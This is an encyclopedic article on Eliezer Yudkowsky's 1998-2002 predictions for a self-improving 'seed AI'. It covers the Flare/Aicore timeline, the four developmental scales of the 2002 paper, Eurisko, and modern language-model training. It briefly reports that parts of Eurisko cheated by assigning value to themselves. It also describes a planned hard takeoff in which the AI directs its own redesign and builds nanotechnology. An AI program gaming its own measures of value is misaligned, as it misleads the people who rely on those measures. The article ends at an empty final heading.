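# The predicted stages of a seed AI, from weak programmer to more than human

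## What a seed AI was meant to be

A seed AI is an artificial intelligence designed to understand, modify and repeatedly improve itself, starting from less than human ability. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on artificial intelligence, coined the term in the late 1990s, and between 1998 and 2002 he described at length how he expected such a program to develop. It would begin as a weak programmer, able to help its makers with small parts of its own code. It would then take over more of the work, pass quickly through the range of human ability and go far beyond it. In his shortest statement of the idea, the mailing-list message *Re: AI* (1999), the AI redesigns itself to be more intelligent, uses the added intelligence to redesign itself again, and continues until it either reaches the limits of its hardware or can invent nanotechnology, the manufacture of objects to atomic specifications.

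The texts use their own terms for levels of ability. An *infrahuman* AI has the same general kind of intelligence as a person but is substantially weaker, though it may beat people in a few fields. A *human-equivalent* AI is about as capable as a person overall, and a *transhuman* AI is more capable than any person; most writers now say "superhuman". In the glossary of *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), a book-length study of how to make such a system benevolent, Yudkowsky divided transhumanity into weak, a lead like Einstein's over the average person, and strong, a lead like a human's over a chimpanzee. He conceded that his definition of human equivalence was arguable, since people have a particular pattern of strengths and weaknesses that a machine need not share. Whether a human-equivalent AI could last for any length of time is disputed.

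A *hard takeoff* is a rise from roughly human ability to far beyond it that happens too fast for people to steer. Yudkowsky gave its length as days or hours in the glossary and as weeks or hours elsewhere in the same book, compared with months or years for a slow takeoff. He advised designers to prepare for a hard takeoff because more was at stake in it, but he also thought it was more likely than a slow one.

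### The texts and their forerunners

Alan Turing had part of the idea in 1950. *Self-improving AI* (Hall, 2007) recounts his estimate that about sixty programmers working at his pace would need fifty years to program an adult mind. He proposed to program a child's mind instead and educate it. A seed AI would not only learn, as Turing's child machine would from its teachers, but also rebuild the machinery it learns with. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good described a feedback cycle that he named the "intelligence explosion". In Yudkowsky's later summary, a sufficiently smart AI could rewrite itself to become smarter, and then use that added intelligence to rewrite itself better. In 1993 the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge popularised the word "Singularity" for the point at which technology produces an intelligence greater than ours.

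Yudkowsky's first long treatment grew out of a challenge by Max More, a transhumanist philosopher, to the assertion that human-level AI implies AI above that level. Yudkowsky tried to specify every principle that would affect the AI's trajectory, and on 7 September 1998 he announced the half-finished result, *Coding a Transhuman AI* (1998). A second version, *Coding a Transhuman AI 2.0a* (2000), followed on 18 May 2000.

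In between, Yudkowsky wrote *The Plan to Singularity* (1999) and revised it until April 2001. He meant it more as a plan of action than a forecast. It describes a series of stages from programming tool to self-rewriting AI and proposes a non-profit organisation to support the work. That organisation, the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, was founded in July 2000 and later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Yudkowsky then added a note declaring much of the plan obsolete. He had come to think a private team might manage with fewer resources, and without the open-source project and new industry on which the plan relied.

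In May 2001 Yudkowsky split *Coding a Transhuman AI* into *General Intelligence and Seed AI*, on the theory of the mind to be built, and *Creating Friendly AI*, on its goals. The most academic text is *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky 2002), a chapter for a book edited by Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin. The book did not appear until 2007, so the chapter is also cited as Yudkowsky (2007). The other texts are web documents that he revised as his views changed, and they are not always consistent with each other.

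### Eurisko, the existing example

In the plan, Yudkowsky named an existing program, Eurisko, by the Stanford computer scientist Douglas Lenat, as the best example of a seed AI, or of any AI. Lenat conceived it in 1976 as the successor to AM, the Automated Mathematician. AM searched for interesting mathematical concepts by making small changes to pieces of Lisp code, guided by hundreds of hand-written heuristics, or rules of thumb. It did well at first and then failed. In *EURISKO* (1983), Lenat attributed the failure to AM's fixed set of heuristics, because AM had no way to find powerful new ones suited to each new field of mathematics it uncovered.

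The obvious remedy was to let the program explore heuristics as it had explored mathematics, but this proved much harder than Lenat expected. Lisp is so close to mathematics that a small change to a Lisp function often yields another meaningful function. But when heuristics were written as single blocks of Lisp code, nearly every change the program made to one produced a useless or harmful rule. Lenat therefore divided each heuristic into dozens of labelled slots, which held its conditions, actions and other properties. Changing one slot then usually produced a rule that still made sense. For example, one heuristic turned "investigate extreme cases" into "investigate cases close to extremes". Yudkowsky, who had read Lenat's papers, reported that many of the new rules crashed, and that Eurisko discarded them and carried on.

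Concepts had the same form as heuristics. The Alicia Patterson Foundation's *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of Its Own* gives the example of Energy Gun, a concept from a war game. Its "Is A" slot lists it as an offensive weapon, a defensive weapon and a physical object in the game. Because heuristics and concepts were stored alike, heuristics could modify heuristics, including the ones that did the modifying. The program worked in three nested loops. It picked a topic such as number theory, then a task within it, such as finding examples of prime palindromes, and then a relevant heuristic, which typically ran for about a minute. Heuristics also managed the workload. One proposed splitting any topic with more than four times the average number of tasks into about three topics.

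Lenat reported results in eight domains, including naval fleet design, three-dimensional chip design and the discovery of heuristics. According to the wiki of LessWrong, a discussion site that Yudkowsky later founded, Eurisko had successes in the fleet-design game Traveller and in chip design. Lenat stored Eurisko's control loops in editable form so that it could rewrite them too, but every attempt ended in bugs. Yudkowsky noted in his glossary that some parts of the program cheated by assigning value to themselves. By 2002 he acknowledged that the results were controversial and perhaps mildly exaggerated. Outsiders could not check the results against the code, which remained unreleased until Lenat's death in 2023.

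Hall judged that AM and Eurisko had come closer than any other programs to the kind of learning AI researchers wanted, but that both then stopped making progress. Critics generalized from such cases, calling it a "bootstrap fallacy" to believe that a machine could improve itself without limit. Yudkowsky interpreted the same history differently, writing in 2001 that Eurisko was in a sense the first attempt at a seed AI but had no general intelligence. Either side would have expected Eurisko to stall, so its stalling does not show which is right. The program does show that software can usefully edit some of its own rules if a person has first found a form in which small edits make sense.

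### A complete mind, but a very weak one

In the 2002 paper, Yudkowsky described human intelligence as a system of many specialised parts that depend on one another. He blamed the failures of AI on "physics envy", the search for one simple principle from which all the abilities of a mind would follow. His design had five levels: code; sensory modalities, the counterparts of sight and hearing; concepts; thoughts; and deliberation, which is sustained reasoning made up of thoughts.

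Evolution cannot assemble a system of this kind all at once. Yudkowsky's example was an eye that needs five genes, each present independently in 20% of a population. Only one animal in 3,125 would have all five, and one part of an eye is of little use without the others. A new part can spread only where the parts it depends on are already common for some other reason. Evolution therefore accumulated a lot of complex machinery first, and general intelligence came last, built on top of it.

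Human designers can plan ahead, so they can include several components that are useless alone but work together. Yudkowsky concluded that they should start with a crude version of the whole system, a "complete but imbecilic mind". Any intelligence it showed would then be a tool for building the rest. He warned that such a mind would be primitive only compared with a human one, and might still need a tremendous amount of machinery.

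This leaves people with most of the early work. Until the parts function together, the only help comes from the unthinking ability of separate components. Once they do function together, which Yudkowsky called a heroic feat in itself, the AI is still very weak. He expected it to understand only small pieces of itself, and to improve them only where the programmers had supplied a clear measure of success. Building a seed AI in his sense still required solving the problem of general intelligence. Recursive self-improvement, in which a better AI becomes better at improving itself, would follow once someone had solved that problem, and was "not a cheap way to achieve AI". In everything he wrote in the paper about the later stages, he assumed that the builders had already had some success.

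He allowed one possible exception. Evolution had produced general intelligence without having any, so a self-modifying program might in theory do the same. This disturbed him because he could see no way to give such a program a human moral outlook. In *Creating Friendly AI* he had already advised designers to assume, for safety's sake, that a system without general intelligence could start an open-ended build-up of complexity. He judged that building a working mind first was the best strategy, but he did not claim to have shown that it was the only one.

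### How a language model is made

No one has built a mind by the method of the 2002 paper. The leading AI systems of 2026 are language models, a kind of neural network, and Yudkowsky had counted neural networks among the standalone tools that were no substitute for a complete mind. To make a language model, engineers write code that specifies a large network of simple arithmetic operations and a procedure for training it, and they gather an enormous quantity of data, chiefly text, including computer programs. The network's *weights*, the numbers that determine what it computes, start at random values. During training, the network predicts the next word or fragment of a word in a stretch of text, and the training program measures the error and shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. Over trillions of words, the weights come to hold what the model has learned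 about language, facts and programming. Developers then train it further on examples of good answers, on ratings of its own answers, and on problems whose solutions a computer can check, such as mathematics and coding exercises. Training, rather than any programmer, sets the many billions of weights, and researchers can so far read only a little of what they encode. If a language model edits the code that runs it, it doesn't change what it has learned. To improve on itself, it has to help with more training, by writing training code, preparing data or running experiments, which produces a new set of weights.

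## The 2000 plan, from programming tool to self-rewriting AI

In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky assumed an AI built from code and rules that people would write at first and the AI would later read and rewrite. The plan's technological timeline has fourteen stages, which he found by working backwards. He had already described the full seed AI in 1998. On 28 April 1999 he realised that a programming language he was sketching could lead to a self-optimizing compiler, which could in turn lead to the seed AI. (A compiler translates the source code that people write into the machine code that a processor runs.) The timeline alternates between Flare, the programming language, and Aicore, the AI.

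### Why AI was to start as a programmer's aid

Yudkowsky believed that a mind was too complex for any one project with realistic funding to build. He expected a closed team to spend all its money on a few simple algorithms and the tools for writing them. He proposed releasing the core of the AI as open-source software and letting an industry grow around it, as one had around Linux. Companies and volunteers would supply most of the AI's content.

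They would need a reason to take part. AI ventures had usually promised investors that they would replace human experts, a promise he considered dangerous to make. He preferred what he called "mundane AI", an unobtrusive aid that would make software cheaper to write, debug and maintain. He put information technology at half of all capital spending in the United States, and large software projects tended to bog down as they grew more complex. People would buy a tool that noticeably cut the cost of these projects, whether or not they believed in a Singularity.

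He also thought source code was the natural subject for an AI, since people have no built-in sense for it. An AI that worked on other people's programs would be a step towards one that could work on its own code. The sales would pay for further development and keep the computer industry healthy, which he was relying on for fast, cheap hardware.

### Tools for programmers

The timeline opens with Flare Zero, a cut-down first version of the Flare programming language. Flare would store programs and data as XML, a text format made of nested, labelled elements. Anyone can add a label to an XML element without disturbing what is already there, so a programmer or a program could add notes to code for other programs to act on. Yudkowsky called this "annotative" programming. Flare Zero would contain no AI, and programmers would still do all the work. He expected a gain as large as the one from object-oriented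 programming for some complex programs, especially those that encode rules first written for people. The AI did not strictly need Flare at the start, but Flare was the easier project, he could hand it to someone else, and it would bring in users and credibility.

Aicore One, also called Chrystalyn, was to be the first AI, an open-source toolkit that matched or exceeded Eurisko. Its general part would handle goals, causes, similarities and the learning of heuristics. The rest would be domain modules, or "domdules", each covering one subject. A domdule would let the AI represent things in its subject, notice simple facts about them, understand how those facts affected a goal, and invent a design that met the goal. A company that wanted to analyse its cash flow would write only a cash-flow domdule, because the general part would supply the planning, prediction and optimization. If the AI had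 learned to look for anomalies in other domains, it could look for them in cash flow after a little experience.

People would still do most of the thinking. They would write the functions that noticed things, label each one by hand and connect the modules. Yudkowsky suspected that two domdules would work together only if whoever wrote one had known about the other. He used the word "crystalline" for such a design, in which every part had a fixed meaning that a person could see at once. Chrystalyn would be able to improve itself somewhat, at least as much as Eurisko could, but it could not alter its own architecture or learn a new domain unaided. He did not consider it intelligent. He expected it to find bugs, move programs from one operating system to another, translate between data formats and learn a user's habits.

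With Flare One, the first complete version of the language, the AI would work inside the programmer's editor. It would help with editing and debugging, search code by meaning, update every part of a program affected by a change, and possibly find old code to reuse. Programmers would still design and write the software, but large projects would become quicker and easier to manage. Yudkowsky worried that the AI's scripts might be too slow for anyone to use. Flare One would also include features for running one program on several processors at once, to prepare for the hardware that a seed AI would need.

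Flare Two would build the AI into the language, probably at least a year later, once programmers had developed their own ways of using Aicore. The main change would be to the system libraries, the ready-made code that programs use to reach files, databases and other services. Programmers would turn each library into a domdule by labelling its functions and training the AI on how people normally used them. Given the end goals, the AI could then use the library by itself, and it could notice when a programmer made a silly mistake with it. Until then, a program's overall logic would exist only in its author's mind or in the documentation. Once the AI could represent some of that logic, it could help design a system as well as type and debug the code.

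### A worldwide pool and a self-optimizing compiler

Aicore Two was to be a major rewrite in Flare, with the most popular domdules built in. It would come with the Planetary AI Pool, a central store of heuristics, concepts and pieces of domdules that AIs had made. For example, one word processor might learn to offer the date and time whenever its user made regular entries in a document. Other word processors could then download the rule, try it and keep it if their users liked it. People would set the common format and use the programs, and the AIs would do the tinkering.

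Yudkowsky did not think the pool would amount to a global mind. It would apply enormous computing power to small adjustments of code, but with no more intelligence than a single participating machine. He also feared that the AIs would find all the easy improvements in the first two days and nothing interesting after that. Still, self-improving programs would now be interacting all over the world, so he planned a first safeguard. Aicore Two would include an interim goal system, still crystalline. A goal system is the part of an AI that represents what it is trying to bring about.

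In the next stage, Yudkowsky hoped that AI would make ordinary software improve with added computing power, as IBM's chess program Deep Blue had. Consumers and companies would then have a reason to keep buying faster machines, and chip makers would have the money to build them.

After Aicore and Flare had been in use for a few years, volunteers would have built a large library of domdules for reading programs. The self-optimizing compiler would combine them. It could translate a program from another language into Flare, treat the Flare version as a prototype, and write a faster program in C++ or assembly language that did the same thing. It could also turn machine code back into readable source code with comments and sensible names. The AI could then understand every part of its own code, if necessary by examining its own program in memory, and so optimize itself. Yudkowsky credited the idea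 to Dan Clemmensen, a fellow Singularitarian.

Yudkowsky expected this stage to be long and gradual, with programmers still experimenting with new kinds of AI. They could use the richest and slowest form of Flare, because the compiler would make the result run as fast as C++. He also hoped that a compiler able to spread ordinary programs over a thousand processors would persuade Intel to put that many on a chip, which could lead to supercomputers with a billion processors. The plan did not depend on this, since hardware takes longer to develop than software.

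In Aicore Three, the AI would begin to link its own modules. People might still have to label the functions and representations, but the AI would match labels in one module to labels in another by studying their similarities and how they varied together. If this also worked on the older domdules, Yudkowsky expected a huge leap in the system's total intelligence, because everything people and AIs had put into it separately would be combined. Developers would also document Aicore's code in a form the AI could understand, and might let it replace as much of that code as possible with its own.

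### The missing creativity and the safe goal system

By this point the AI could read, rewrite and reconnect its own parts, and share the results with copies around the world. Yudkowsky thought a runaway rise might begin here, but he did not expect it to. He considered self-reference necessary but not sufficient, because an AI that can make its existing design run better cannot necessarily think of a different one. For that it needed "a fundamental spark of creativity, of smartness", and he was not sure that Aicore Three would have it. He guessed that it would be a superbly optimized program with perhaps a few interesting new tricks. It might manage all kinds of feats with code and still be unable to do scientific research or hold a philosophical conversation.

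This was a judgement about where ability would run out, and he offered no way to measure the spark or predict when it would appear. He thought this stage could produce either a Singularity or a real intelligence below human level. In case he was wrong, he wanted Aicore Three to have a safe and fairly complete goal system, no longer crystalline, with almost all the precautions he would want in a real AI. These safeguards would be in place before the project deliberately tried to build a mind that could surpass people.

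### From ubiquitous AI to Transcendence

If progress went on long enough, Flare and Aicore would merge. People would program by telling an AI what they wanted, in ordinary language, and the AI would either do it or write the program. All public software would combine into what Yudkowsky called the World Wide Program. He included this stage, "ubiquitous AI", mainly because it would interest journalists. He was not sure it would happen, and a seed AI did not require it.

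He was not sure it would be a good thing either, and thought it could be nearly as bad as nanotechnology. One of his concerns was employment. New jobs had always replaced the ones technology destroyed, but people could retrain only so fast, and in the economy of 2000 a sudden jump in productivity would cause mass unemployment. He proposed speeding up the applications that would help people adapt, such as AI teachers, and not the others.

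Elisson, the full seed AI, would be a separate research project based on the best version of Aicore. It would start as soon as resources were available, probably around Aicore Two, but would contribute directly to the timeline only from Aicore Three onwards. The researchers would explain every level of the system to the AI, including the low-level code, the design of the mind and the reasons for that design. They would also give it the goal of thinking better, defined as representing, predicting and manipulating reality more successfully.

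Yudkowsky thought that invention would follow soon after full self-understanding. In theory, a program could find any new design by searching through all possible designs, but this is far too slow in practice. He argued that a self-modifying mind that understood how such searches work should be able to shorten them. He expected Elisson to need an immense amount of top-level talent, and wrote that all the earlier stages existed only to create the largest possible base of support for Elisson, or for another AI project if Elisson failed.

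He called the last stage "Transcendence". A version of Elisson running on the project's own computers would rewrite itself with much greater creativity, show flashes of intelligence and be visibly limited by its hardware. The team would then quietly rent a supercomputer, perhaps for a few days at a cost of a couple of million dollars. If the best machine available was still too weak, they would continue their research and try again on a better one. On adequate hardware the AI would redesign itself repeatedly, and he thought it was very unlikely to stop at human level.

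From then on the AI would direct the work, and people would provide equipment. Yudkowsky suggested that the Institute keep a small laboratory with a scanning tunnelling microscope, a DNA sequencer and a protein synthesis machine. He expected the AI to use these to develop full molecular nanotechnology in about two days, though he admitted that he was no expert and that his estimate might be far off.

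### The dates, and what became of Flare

Yudkowsky's announcement *SITE*, posted on 1 January 2000, set 2010 as the target date for AI, provided that work began soon. In the plan itself he preferred 2005. If progress continued at the same rate, however, he expected AI around 2020 and nanotechnology around 2010, and he believed that nanotechnological weapons could destroy humanity. The target was the date by which AI had to arrive to come before nanotechnology.

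Yudkowsky labelled his schedule for the early stages "wild guesses". He expected Flare Zero to be public within six months to a year. Aicore One would do something impressive two to three years after he handed Flare over, and a version fit for business would take about another year. He expected a substantial user base to take at least four years, so he conceded that 2005 was a little unrealistic, but he thought six more years might be enough for the rest. He estimated that getting started would cost about $100,000, and that he would need $300,000 available to be sure of lasting three years.

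Yudkowsky declared large parts of the plan obsolete on 1 September 2000, according to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, a chronology begun by Issa Rice. He compressed the plan's timeline into three stages of a seed AI, which the private team would design, and kept the original as a fallback in case seed AI proved harder than he expected.

The plan to build Flare lasted a while longer than the timeline. In April 2001 Yudkowsky told prospective volunteers that work could not start without at least one full-time person to run it. That July, Yudkowsky and Myshkin (2001) announced the project's formal launch in *Fwd*, with the programmer Dmitriy Myshkin as leader. On the project's web page, the Singularity Institute (2001) described Flare as a proposal still being designed, and hoped to have the first line of code written in late August. Flare was still meant to let the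 AI examine and tinker with its own source code. But the Institute already thought work on the AI would probably begin before Flare was ready, in which case the programmers would have to imitate Flare in Python, an existing language.

The Institute officially cancelled Flare in 2003, according to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. In *Yudkowsky and MIRI*, the blogger jefftk (2017) quoted a 2003 recruitment page in which Yudkowsky told prospective seed AI programmers that they would probably work in Java.

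## The four scales of development in the 2002 paper

*Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* describes an AI's development on four scales: how well it understands code, how far it can continue improving itself, how much of the improvement comes from the AI rather than its programmers, and how intelligent it is overall. Yudkowsky called the stages on these scales "epochs". The 2000 plan instead listed products in the order people would have to build and release them.

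The epochs had no dates. He suggested that readers who disliked discussing advanced AI could read the epochs as descriptions of any mind with access to its own code and some general intelligence to apply to it. Those readers could then judge whether the distinctions made sense without first deciding whether anyone could build such a mind.

| Scale | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 | Stage 4 | Stages left out |
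|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding of code | Rewrites code but keeps the algorithm | Swaps algorithms that serve the same purpose | Can invent algorithms | Can invent new processes of thought | None |
| Self-improvement | Fixed routines that run out | Search, at a steeply rising cost | Many possible improvements, but only programmers open up new kinds | Some of the AI's own improvements open up new kinds | Open-ended improvement |
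| Source of improvement | AI adds no more than a compiler | AI adds a little | AI does significant work, programmers supply the creativity | Both do the same kind of work, programmers ahead | Equal shares; AI ahead |
| Overall intelligence | Tool-level | Prehuman | Infrahuman | – | Human-equivalent; transhuman |

### Understanding code

Yudkowsky called the ability on this scale "holonic" understanding, a word he took from the writer Arthur Koestler. Something is holonic if it is both made of parts and part of something larger. A piece of code, for example, consists of instructions and does a job within a program. Someone who understands it can explain how it works and what it is for. An AI higher on the scale can follow this connection further, from single instructions up to the workings of a whole mind.

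A stack, a common programming device, can illustrate all four stages. It is a store from which a program always takes the newest item first, as people take plates from the top of a pile. Programmers usually build one as an array or a linked list. An array keeps the items side by side in memory, with a counter to mark the top. In a linked list, the items can be anywhere in memory, and each one stores the address of the item beneath it. Arrays are usually faster, but the program has to reserve space for them. A linked list can grow one item at a time but needs extra memory for the addresses.

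At the lowest stage, the AI can change code without changing the algorithm, the step-by-step method the code carries out. Given a stack built as an array, it might keep the counter in the processor's fastest memory or delete an instruction that has no effect. The stack would run faster but still be an array. An optimizing compiler can do this, and Yudkowsky did not count it as real understanding.

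At the next stage, the AI has simple beliefs about what code is for. It knows that the array and the linked list both return the newest item first, so it can replace one with the other where that suits the program, perhaps because the number of items is unpredictable. Nearly every instruction in the stack would change, but the rest of the program would work as before. Yudkowsky wrote that this was already beyond the AI of 2002, at least if the AI had to work it out for itself.

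Yudkowsky used the stack example only for that stage, but it can be extended to the third, where the AI can connect a simple measure of how well it is thinking to the algorithm responsible. His examples of such measures were how fast a concept comes to mind and how useful it turns out to be. Suppose the AI keeps ideas it has set aside on a stack, and finds that the useful ones come back late because newer, less useful ones are on top of them. It could trace the delay to the newest-first rule and invent a different structure that returns the ideas with the best record first. The new structure might be worse, because keeping the ideas in order takes time. Yudkowsky required only that the AI could invent and test new algorithms, and said explicitly that they need not be good.

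At the highest stage, the AI has a concept of intelligence as the product of the whole system. It can connect that concept to what it observes of its own thinking, and from there to its source code and stored data. It could consider how setting ideas aside helps to solve problems. It might then invent a background process that compares the stored ideas and interrupts when it finds two that share a structure. It would have to fit this process in with its memory and attention so that the whole mind still worked. Here too, the invention need not be better than what it replaced.

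The order of the stages resembles a rule in the glossary of *Creating Friendly AI*. Yudkowsky writes there that the four functions of the 2000 plan's domain modules have to come in this order: representing, noticing, understanding, and inventing.

### Improving itself

The self-improvement scale describes what happens after the AI has made the improvements it can see. At the lowest stage, it applies a limited set of rigid routines in the same way everywhere. Once these routines have dealt with every opportunity they can detect, they are of no further use. An optimizing compiler may make many such changes, but Yudkowsky did not regard them as self-improvements or design improvements.

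At the second stage, the AI finds improvements by a process about as complex as a classical search tree, the method chess programs use to examine possible moves. In his glossary, Yudkowsky explained search trees with tic-tac-toe, which has nine possible first moves and eight replies to each, so a program has to consider 72 positions after two moves. Searching through changes to a program has the same difficulty. With ten possible changes at each step, there are 1,000 sequences of three changes and a million sequences of six. More computing power sometimes finds an extra improvement, but the computing power needed grows exponentially while the benefit grows only linearly. The AI cannot find some kinds of improvement however much computing power it has.

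The third stage begins when the AI is a good enough programmer to see many complex improvements at any time, even if most of them are minor. It usually still has some left to make when the programmers next upgrade it, and the upgrade lets it see more. But it depends on people for every real advance in what it can see. At the fourth stage, its own changes sometimes make it smart or creative enough to see improvements it could not have seen before. This is recursive self-improvement, which the scale reaches only at this stage.

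Yudkowsky did not place Eurisko on this scale. It probably belongs at the search stage, since it tried out changes and eventually ran out of useful ones. Its ability to alter its own rule-changing rules is not enough to put it at the fourth stage, because the scale is based on whether changes reveal new possibilities, and Eurisko's alterations did not reveal enough of them to keep it going.

### The programmers' share and overall intelligence

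All four stages on the scale for the source of improvement fall within programmer-dominated development, when most progress still comes from people. At the lowest stage, a programmer working with the AI is not noticeably more effective than one with an ordinary optimizing compiler. At the second, the AI understands a handful of its components and can improve them. Very occasionally, a major upgrade by the programmers lets it make some further improvements of its own. Yudkowsky thought these improvements would be useful only as a measure of progress and would not significantly speed up the project.

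The third stage is "strongly" programmer-dominated. The AI may have taken over a significant part of the work, and may even need its own programming skills to keep running, but nearly all progress still depends on the programmers' creativity. The fourth stage is "weakly" programmer-dominated. The AI and the programmers make roughly the same kinds of improvement, but the programmers are better at it. Yudkowsky also put an AI at this stage if the programmers were ahead only because they had more working time, whether from their numbers or the AI's slow speed.

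The scale of overall intelligence has only three stages: tool-level, prehuman and infrahuman. A tool-level AI does what its programmers directly specify, or learns in one domain by a method they have chosen. A prehuman AI is a complete mind, with some parts that people would recognise and some mind-like behaviour, but its intelligence does not amount to a significant part of human intelligence. Yudkowsky wrote that a toaster oven is not a "prehuman chef", but a general kitchen robot might be. His test for an infrahuman AI was whether people who talked to it recognised a mind at the other end. An AI that could not communicate with other minds or form an idea of them, even in a primitive way, and could not learn to, would fail whatever else it could do.

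Yudkowsky added that tool-level AI was "highly overrated" as a step towards anything more complex, although he had based the 2000 plan on such tools. His 2001 glossary had included tool-level programs, and programs with only one of the abilities that make up a mind, under the term "prehuman". By 2002 a prehuman AI had to be a complete system, however primitive.

### Why there are four scales

Yudkowsky thought that an AI might begin to improve its own thinking fairly early, without those improvements leading to many others. Separate scales let him describe an AI that changed itself usefully every day while people were still responsible for nearly all its progress. On a single scale, such an AI might seem close to runaway self-improvement.

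He distinguished between being able to invent something and being able to improve on the programmers' work. The second depends on how skilled the AI is compared with the programmers, and on how much effort each side puts into a given part of the system. An AI could reach the top of the code scale, inventing new mental processes and fitting them into itself, yet contribute almost nothing because the programmers' versions were always better. Another AI might understand much less but rank higher on the scale for the source of improvement because it did a great deal of routine work.

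Compilers show that effort can make up for a lack of understanding. A person may still do better than a compiler on a short, time-critical piece of assembly language, the readable form of machine code. But people no longer write most code this way, because it is very boring and they can gain more by improving the program's design. A compiler can spend far more effort on low-level details than anyone would want to. Yudkowsky concluded that an AI could improve on a programmer's work before it was as intelligent as a person. With a built-in sense for code, it might be a better programmer than any human while still infrahuman overall.

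The scales are partly linked. An optimizing compiler marks the bottom of three of them, and Yudkowsky wrote that an AI without significant intelligence would never understand code better than such a compiler does. He conceded that some barrier might prevent humans from ever designing a general intelligence, even though 750 megabytes of DNA can specify a thinking being. In that case, no AI would reach the upper parts of the scales.

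### The first tasks of a young AI

Before the whole system works, the programmers can get some help from simpler methods. Yudkowsky considered an optimizing compiler an obvious but tiny step, because it makes a program faster without organising it any better. Directed evolution would be a somewhat larger step. A computer generates many variants of a small component, scores them on a clearly defined measure, and makes further variants of the best. But the changes are blind, and he saw no reason to depend on blind trial and error in a project meant to build something intelligent.

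Once the AI had some understanding, it would start on components of about the same size, either single elements of a system or a few that worked together. The programmers would probably have to explain what these were for. They might, for instance, ask the AI to make one memory routine faster without losing accuracy. The AI could not yet decide whether the mind needed that routine, or whether a different kind of memory would be better.

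Yudkowsky did not think the AI would have any special difficulty understanding itself. A weak AI would be bad at understanding any complex system with many levels, including itself. As it got better at understanding such systems, it should be able to work on larger parts of itself.

Even a very limited designer could be useful, because people are bad at some simple work. They get bored adjusting small details. The brain also relies on enormous numbers of slow neurons working at once, and a person cannot exchange that capacity for speed when a problem is easy. A computer can run through a long series of simple steps very quickly. Yudkowsky therefore expected the young AI to do work that a programmer could do but would not do thoroughly.

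In the long run, he wanted programmers to stay out of the work of learning and refining "concept kernels", his term for the core of a concept, the pattern that a mind extracts from its experience. He thought the AI would develop faults if people kept using their own programming skills to help with this. Once it was advanced enough, the AI could use its own reasoning instead. Some tasks would therefore pass to the AI because it had to do them for itself, even if a programmer could have done them better at the time.

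The arrangement depends heavily on the measures the programmers supply. A memory routine that returns the first thing it finds will score well for speed but may be useless. Someone who understands the routine's purpose would notice this, but a young AI may not. This is probably why Yudkowsky restricted the arrangement to parts with simple, clear measures, though this restriction also limits how much of the mind the AI could work on. A sorting routine is easy to score, but a change to the way a mind chooses what to think about is much harder.

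### The stages left out

After setting out the scales, Yudkowsky pointed out that three of them were incomplete. The scale for the source of improvement left out the next stages, in which the AI would contribute about as much as its programmers and then more. The self-improvement scale stopped short of open-ended improvement, and the intelligence scale stopped short of human-equivalent and transhuman AI. He wrote that these subjects were "generally considered taboo within the field of AI". Earlier researchers had claimed that their programs would match people, and after the programs fell short, later researchers became reluctant to discuss the matter at all.

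He then discussed the missing stages anyway. Open-ended improvement would begin at the point where progress could continue without human programmers. By the time the AI had made all the improvements it could see, those improvements would have made it intelligent enough to see the next set. He admitted he had no idea where this point was, or how fast the AI would improve after reaching it.

Yudkowsky had already made the idea part of his definition of a seed AI in a list of terms he posted in December 2001. He explained that the builders only had to reach some bounded level of intelligence, not superintelligence, after which the AI could go on improving its own source code indefinitely. So he seems to have left the stage off the scale because of his academic readers, not because he doubted it.

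Yudkowsky's glossary defines terms for the top of the intelligence scale. An AI is human-equivalent in a domain if it can understand human concepts and do work as good as a person's. He used the looser term "near-human" for an AI slightly above or below human intelligence, or above it in some abilities and below it in others. Such an AI could deal with people as an equal. In a hard takeoff it would exist very briefly, if at all, and the 2002 paper likewise argues that AI would not stay at the human level for long.

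Yudkowsky gave a short argument that an AI could come to do as much as its programmers. If people have built an AI and improved it until it is roughly as capable as a person, they have shown that someone of human ability can improve its source code. He thought it would be "biological chauvinism" to insist that the AI could never learn to do the same. This is a good reason to expect that such an AI could contribute, but it doesn't show that the AI would contribute an equal share, because a large team can do far more than one of its members. Yudkowsky's definition of weak domination allows for this case, since the programmers may be ahead only because there are more of them. To overtake them, the AI would need more speed, more copies of itself or greater skill.

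### Which stages could be observed

Yudkowsky gave no numerical thresholds for the stages and proposed a test only for infrahuman AI. Some of the other stages would be fairly easy to recognise. For example, an experimenter could give an AI a program that uses an array, explain what the program has to do, and see whether the AI replaces the array with a linked list when that would help. The experimenter would also need to use unfamiliar examples, because an AI might have learned that substitution from a textbook. The instructions would have to reveal little of the solution, since Yudkowsky wanted the AI to work it out for itself.

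The top of the code scale is much harder to test. An observer can see that an AI has invented a new mental process that works, but not whether the AI began from a concept of intelligence or just made a lucky change. Evolution produced every process in the human mind without any concept of intelligence, so a successful invention does not prove that the inventor had one. To find out, researchers would have to examine the AI's reasoning, or ask it to predict the effects of many different changes before trying them.

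On the self-improvement scale, the lower stages should leave clear evidence in a project's records. Fixed routines stop finding improvements, and a search needs many times more computing power for each further gain. The two highest stages are harder to tell apart, because Yudkowsky did not explain how to measure "smartness" or how to tell when an AI has opened up a new region of possible designs. Programmers could get some evidence by letting the AI improve itself for a while without upgrading it themselves, then giving the old and new versions equal computing power to find further improvements. If only the new version found important ones, the AI's own changes would have made it better at finding improvements, though the result would depend on what the programmers counted as important.

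The share of code an AI writes is a poor measure of the source of improvement, although it is the most obvious one. An AI can write most of the code at the strongly programmer-dominated stage, because that stage depends on whose ideas produce the progress. The AI company Anthropic has said its developers use AI to write more than 80 percent of the code for its AI systems, but Der Spiegel (2026) reported that they have to check this code line by line and that people still decide which parts of the code the AI should improve. Better measures would be how much a project slowed down without the AI, and whether it could make any progress without the programmers. To tell strong from weak domination, experts could compare improvements by the AI and by people without knowing which were which.

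The test for infrahuman AI needs only a conversation, but the result depends on who is judging, because some people will see a mind in a program that merely produces suitable phrases and others will never see one in a machine. The only test for prehuman AI is "some mind-like behaviors", and an observer would have to look inside the system to find the parts that people would recognise. It is also unclear how to classify an AI that is far better than people at some things and far worse at others. Yudkowsky allowed an infrahuman AI to excel in a few domains, but did not explain how many would make it more than infrahuman. In his glossary, he mentioned a proposal to define the highest levels by capacity, with three or four times a human's for a transhuman mind and perhaps a hundred or a thousand times for a superintelligence. An engineer could measure computing capacity, but two programs can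 use the same hardware and differ greatly in intelligence.

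## Speed, copying and the other advantages of an AI

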